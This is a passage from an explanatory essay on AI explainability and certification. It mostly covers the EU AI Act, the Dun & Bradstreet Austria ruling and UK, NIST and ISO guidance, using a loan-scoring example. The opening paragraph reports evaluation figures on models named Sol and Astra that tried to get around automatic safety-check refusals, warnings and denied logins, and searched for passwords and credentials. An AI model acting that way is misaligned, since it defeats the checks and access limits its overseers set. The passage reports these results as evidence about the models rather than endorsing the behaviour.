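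The bank can also reuse some evidence about general dispositions, especially if it replaces the rule with a language model. If that model has lied to applicants at home, the bank should expect it to lie abroad. Comparisons between models may carry over better than exact rates. Sol tried to get around a refusal from an automatic safety check in 5% of OpenAI's runs, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or a denied login, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so they are some evidence that the improvement is general, although the rates differ greatly between the tests. Astra did not improve on every behavior, since it received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

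The bank needs local evidence for almost everything else. It has to find out how many applicants in the new country repay their loans, how well the score separates them from those who don't, and whether 60 is still a sensible threshold. It could answer some of these questions from past loans there before lending any money. But those records usually show repayment only for people who got a loan, so the bank can't learn directly from them how many rejected applicants would have repaid. To find out how the new loan officers will use the score, the bank has to watch the model in use, and check again when the applicants, the staff or the model change.

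## How laws and standards tie explanation and trustworthiness to use

Before the bank uses its loan model in another country, it has to find out what the law there requires. In the European Union, those requirements depend largely on what the bank uses the model for and whom the model affects. EU rules on AI rely mainly on three of the five senses of context: audience, purpose, and inputs and setting. The contrast class has a small part in one court judgment. Lawmakers have mostly left regulators and judges to decide how good an explanation has to be.

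### Intended purpose and high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides responsibility between providers, who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose, so performance under the Act always depends on the intended use.

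The intended purpose also determines how strict the rules are. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2026). The bank's formula might fall outside the Act altogether if someone wrote it by hand, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. If the bank buys a neural network instead, the high-risk rules apply if the seller offers it for scoring loan applicants, but probably not if the seller offers the same network for deciding which customers get a newsletter.

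The bank can't avoid the rules by buying the newsletter product and using it to score applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way may take on a provider's obligations.

Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

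| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but it depends on the high-risk category |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

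Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption depends on changes to the design, not the setting, even though the definition of intended purpose includes the setting. A bank could therefore introduce a network in November 2027 and probably keep it outside these rules for years, even if very different people began applying for loans.

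### What deployers and applicants can ask for

Under Article 13, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. When appropriate, they must also report how the system performs for particular groups. For example, a seller who knew that a network performed badly for people who often change jobs would have to tell the bank.

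But providers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so Article 13 doesn't clearly require every high-risk system to have this ability. It also gives applicants no rights directly. Their rights are in Article 86, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. For our applicant, the bank might have to say that its loan officer saw a score of 50, normally refuses anyone below 60, and found no reason to make an exception.

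Article 86 doesn't specify what she should be able to do with the explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must let people challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the bank would have to say more about how she got a score of 50.

The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated, and an opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect. Article 86 could matter most when a loan officer sees the score but decides for herself. It has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether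 anyone can use the right before then.

### The refused phone contract

The GDPR right is already in force, and the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what it requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

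The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. It declined to reveal more because it considered its method a trade secret. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the exact ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

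The Court of Justice instead started from the purpose of the explanation. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. CK was therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement on its own. A full trace of a neural network's computation would fail for the same reason.

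The loan rule is a borderline case because "income plus 5 times years" is a formula, but not a complex one. The bank might therefore satisfy the Court by printing it in words beside the applicant's own figures.

The Court added that, for credit scoring, a national court could find it sufficient to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations Wachter and colleagues proposed. Such an explanation compares our applicant's refusal with an approval, so it already includes a contrast class.

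If the bank's file wrongly says she has been in her job for 2 years, a counterfactual about her time in the job would show her that the mistake matters. The GDPR separately gives her the right to see the file. A counterfactual would be less useful if she thought the rule was unfair to young people, because she would then need to know how the rule treats others. The Court left national judges to decide whether a counterfactual is enough in a particular case.

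The words "actually applied" rule out the comforting but false explanations that Nyrup and Robinson would count as good for some purposes. But the phrase doesn't clearly require explanatory faithfulness, since a judge who accepts counterfactuals may be asking only for behavioural faithfulness.

The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria can't exclude access in all such cases, as its law generally did. CK needs a short explanation that she can use, while a judge may need the formula to check whether that explanation is true.

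### Guidance in Britain, the United States and international standards

Guidance outside the EU gives organisations more freedom to choose what to explain. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in 2020 by the Information Commissioner's Office (Britain's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six kinds of explanation. An organisation can explain the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data went into it, how the organisation made it fair, how safely and accurately the system performs, or what effects its use may have.

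Five contextual factors help the organisation decide which of these to put first: the domain, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. A bank might begin with the reasons and the data, so that an applicant could correct or contest them, while a hospital with minutes to act might begin with safety and performance. The guidance leaves these priorities largely to the organisation, and it is not a statutory code.

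In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by the US standards agency NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose first that a system should supply reasons or evidence for its outputs. The second principle is that the intended audience should be able to understand them, so what satisfies it varies with the audience. The third, which doesn't depend on the audience, is that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The fourth concerns inputs and setting, and says that the system should operate only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A full trace of how a system reached its output would meet the third principle but fail the second for almost any applicant.

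NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) similarly distinguishes "explainability", an account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, from "interpretability", what the output means in light of the system's purpose. It treats trustworthiness as a balance between qualities such as safety, privacy and fairness, with the right balance depending on the context of use.

*ISO/IEC TS 6254* (2025), a technical specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, starts from stakeholders' aims. It describes methods of explanation and which aims they suit at different stages of a system's life, so it is more useful for choosing a method than for proving that a model is explainable.

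*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) suggests a way to decide how much explanation is worth providing, which none of these documents calculates. An organisation first identifies the audience, the operating conditions, the possible harm and the legal requirements. It then looks at which technical tools are available. Finally, it chooses how much to explain about the whole system and about individual decisions, taking into account the costs, including those of creating and storing records of decisions.

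In one example, a partly self-driving car fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. An investigator needs detailed records of how the car made its decisions, which would overwhelm the driver.

Beaudouin and colleagues hold that explanations are worth providing only when their total benefit to society exceeds their cost. Suppose clearer refusal letters would cost a bank 50,000 euros a year and help 200 wrongly refused people get loans. If each loan is worth 1,000 euros to the borrower and earns the bank 100, the total benefit is 220,000 euros. But the bank receives only 20,000 of this, so it would lose 30,000 by sending the letters. A bank that counted only its own gains would therefore choose the less clear letters. This is a reason to have someone else check the calculation, and Beaudouin and colleagues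 propose review by an independent body.

### Whether flexible rules can be audited

Two inspectors could disagree about whether an explanation is "appropriate" or "meaningful", which makes flexible rules hard to enforce and lets a company choose an audience or purpose that is easy to satisfy. The bank could explain its network to its own engineers, or write letters that reduce complaints without helping anyone contest a refusal. Among the high-risk uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those for identifying faces, currently involve assessment by an outside body, so the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own product.

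Providers can abuse intended purpose in the same way, since they write it themselves. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observed that the concept fits general-purpose systems poorly and that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their terms of use to limit their obligations.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would make this harder. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. If a company forbids credit scoring in its terms but its sales video shows a bank scoring applicants, it would still be selling a high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act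 authoritatively.

Under the Digital Omnibus, a part of a product counts as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It also counts if its failure would endanger them, whatever the provider intended. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid this classification just by describing a component as a convenience.

Lawmakers can address the wider problem by specifying whom an explanation is for and what it must do. The Court of Justice did much of this for the GDPR when it held that an explanation has to help the affected person contest the decision. Under that test, it doesn't matter whether the explanation satisfies the bank's engineers or reduces complaints.

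A regulator could turn such a rule into a test. It might give 200 people each a refusal letter and a copy of the file it was based on, with an important mistake planted in half the files. The bank's letters would pass if at least 80% of the people with a faulty file found the mistake and no more than 10% of the others reported one that wasn't there. The regulator could separately check whether the letters were true by entering the changes they describe into the model. A bank that promised approval with 2 more years in the job would fail if the model still rejected the application.

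Other regulators might choose figures different from 80% and 10%, but once a regulator has published its figures, a bank and its critics can agree on whether the letters pass. The criterion that Merry and colleagues propose for whole models could work the same way if a rule specified who must understand the annotations and what they must do with them.

An explanation that works for one audience may not work for another. Letters that help applicants find mistakes may be useless to an auditor looking for discrimination, who has to compare many decisions. EU law partly addresses this by imposing separate duties towards deployers, affected people and authorities, but the EU has been slower to define what satisfies those duties. Under the AI Act, a provider that complies with an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Delays in writing those standards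 were one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

### Certifying a model and certifying a use

Certification of a high-risk system under the Act is for a particular use. A conformity assessment establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements, many of which refer to its intended purpose. A change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters that purpose. An assessment of the bank's network for scoring loans would therefore not cover using it to choose between job applicants, even if its weights were unchanged. The original assessment can cover some changes to the network if the provider plans them in advance.

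General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, don't fit this arrangement because people use them for so many things. The Act defines them by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, and gives their providers duties that don't depend on any one intended use. Under Article 53, providers must document how they trained and tested a model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also publish a summary of the training content and follow a copyright policy. Most of the documentation duties don't apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risks.

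Providers of the most capable models have further duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the requirement to test these models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to reduce any risks at EU level. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

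These duties produce information about the model that other companies can reuse, but they don't certify that the model is trustworthy. If a software company builds a credit-scoring product on a language model, it can get the training record and test results from the model's provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, though, the company itself will have to assess the finished product for credit scoring. The same language model could be part of one product that passes its assessment and another that fails.

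A certificate for a model alone can still be valuable if it states a property that doesn't depend on how the model is used, such as one proved for all possible inputs. It could also record that the model failed fewer than 1% of a named set of tests, as long as readers don't take this as its failure rate elsewhere.

Even a certificate for a particular use covers a type of use rather than each place where the system operates. "Predicting sepsis in hospital patients" is a fairly specific purpose, but the results for Epic's model showed that a provider could test a system honestly for that purpose and still not know the right alarm level for a new hospital. The Act requires providers to describe circumstances that affect accuracy and to keep reviewing experience from use. This should reveal some differences between hospitals, but only a local test could support a certificate for one hospital.
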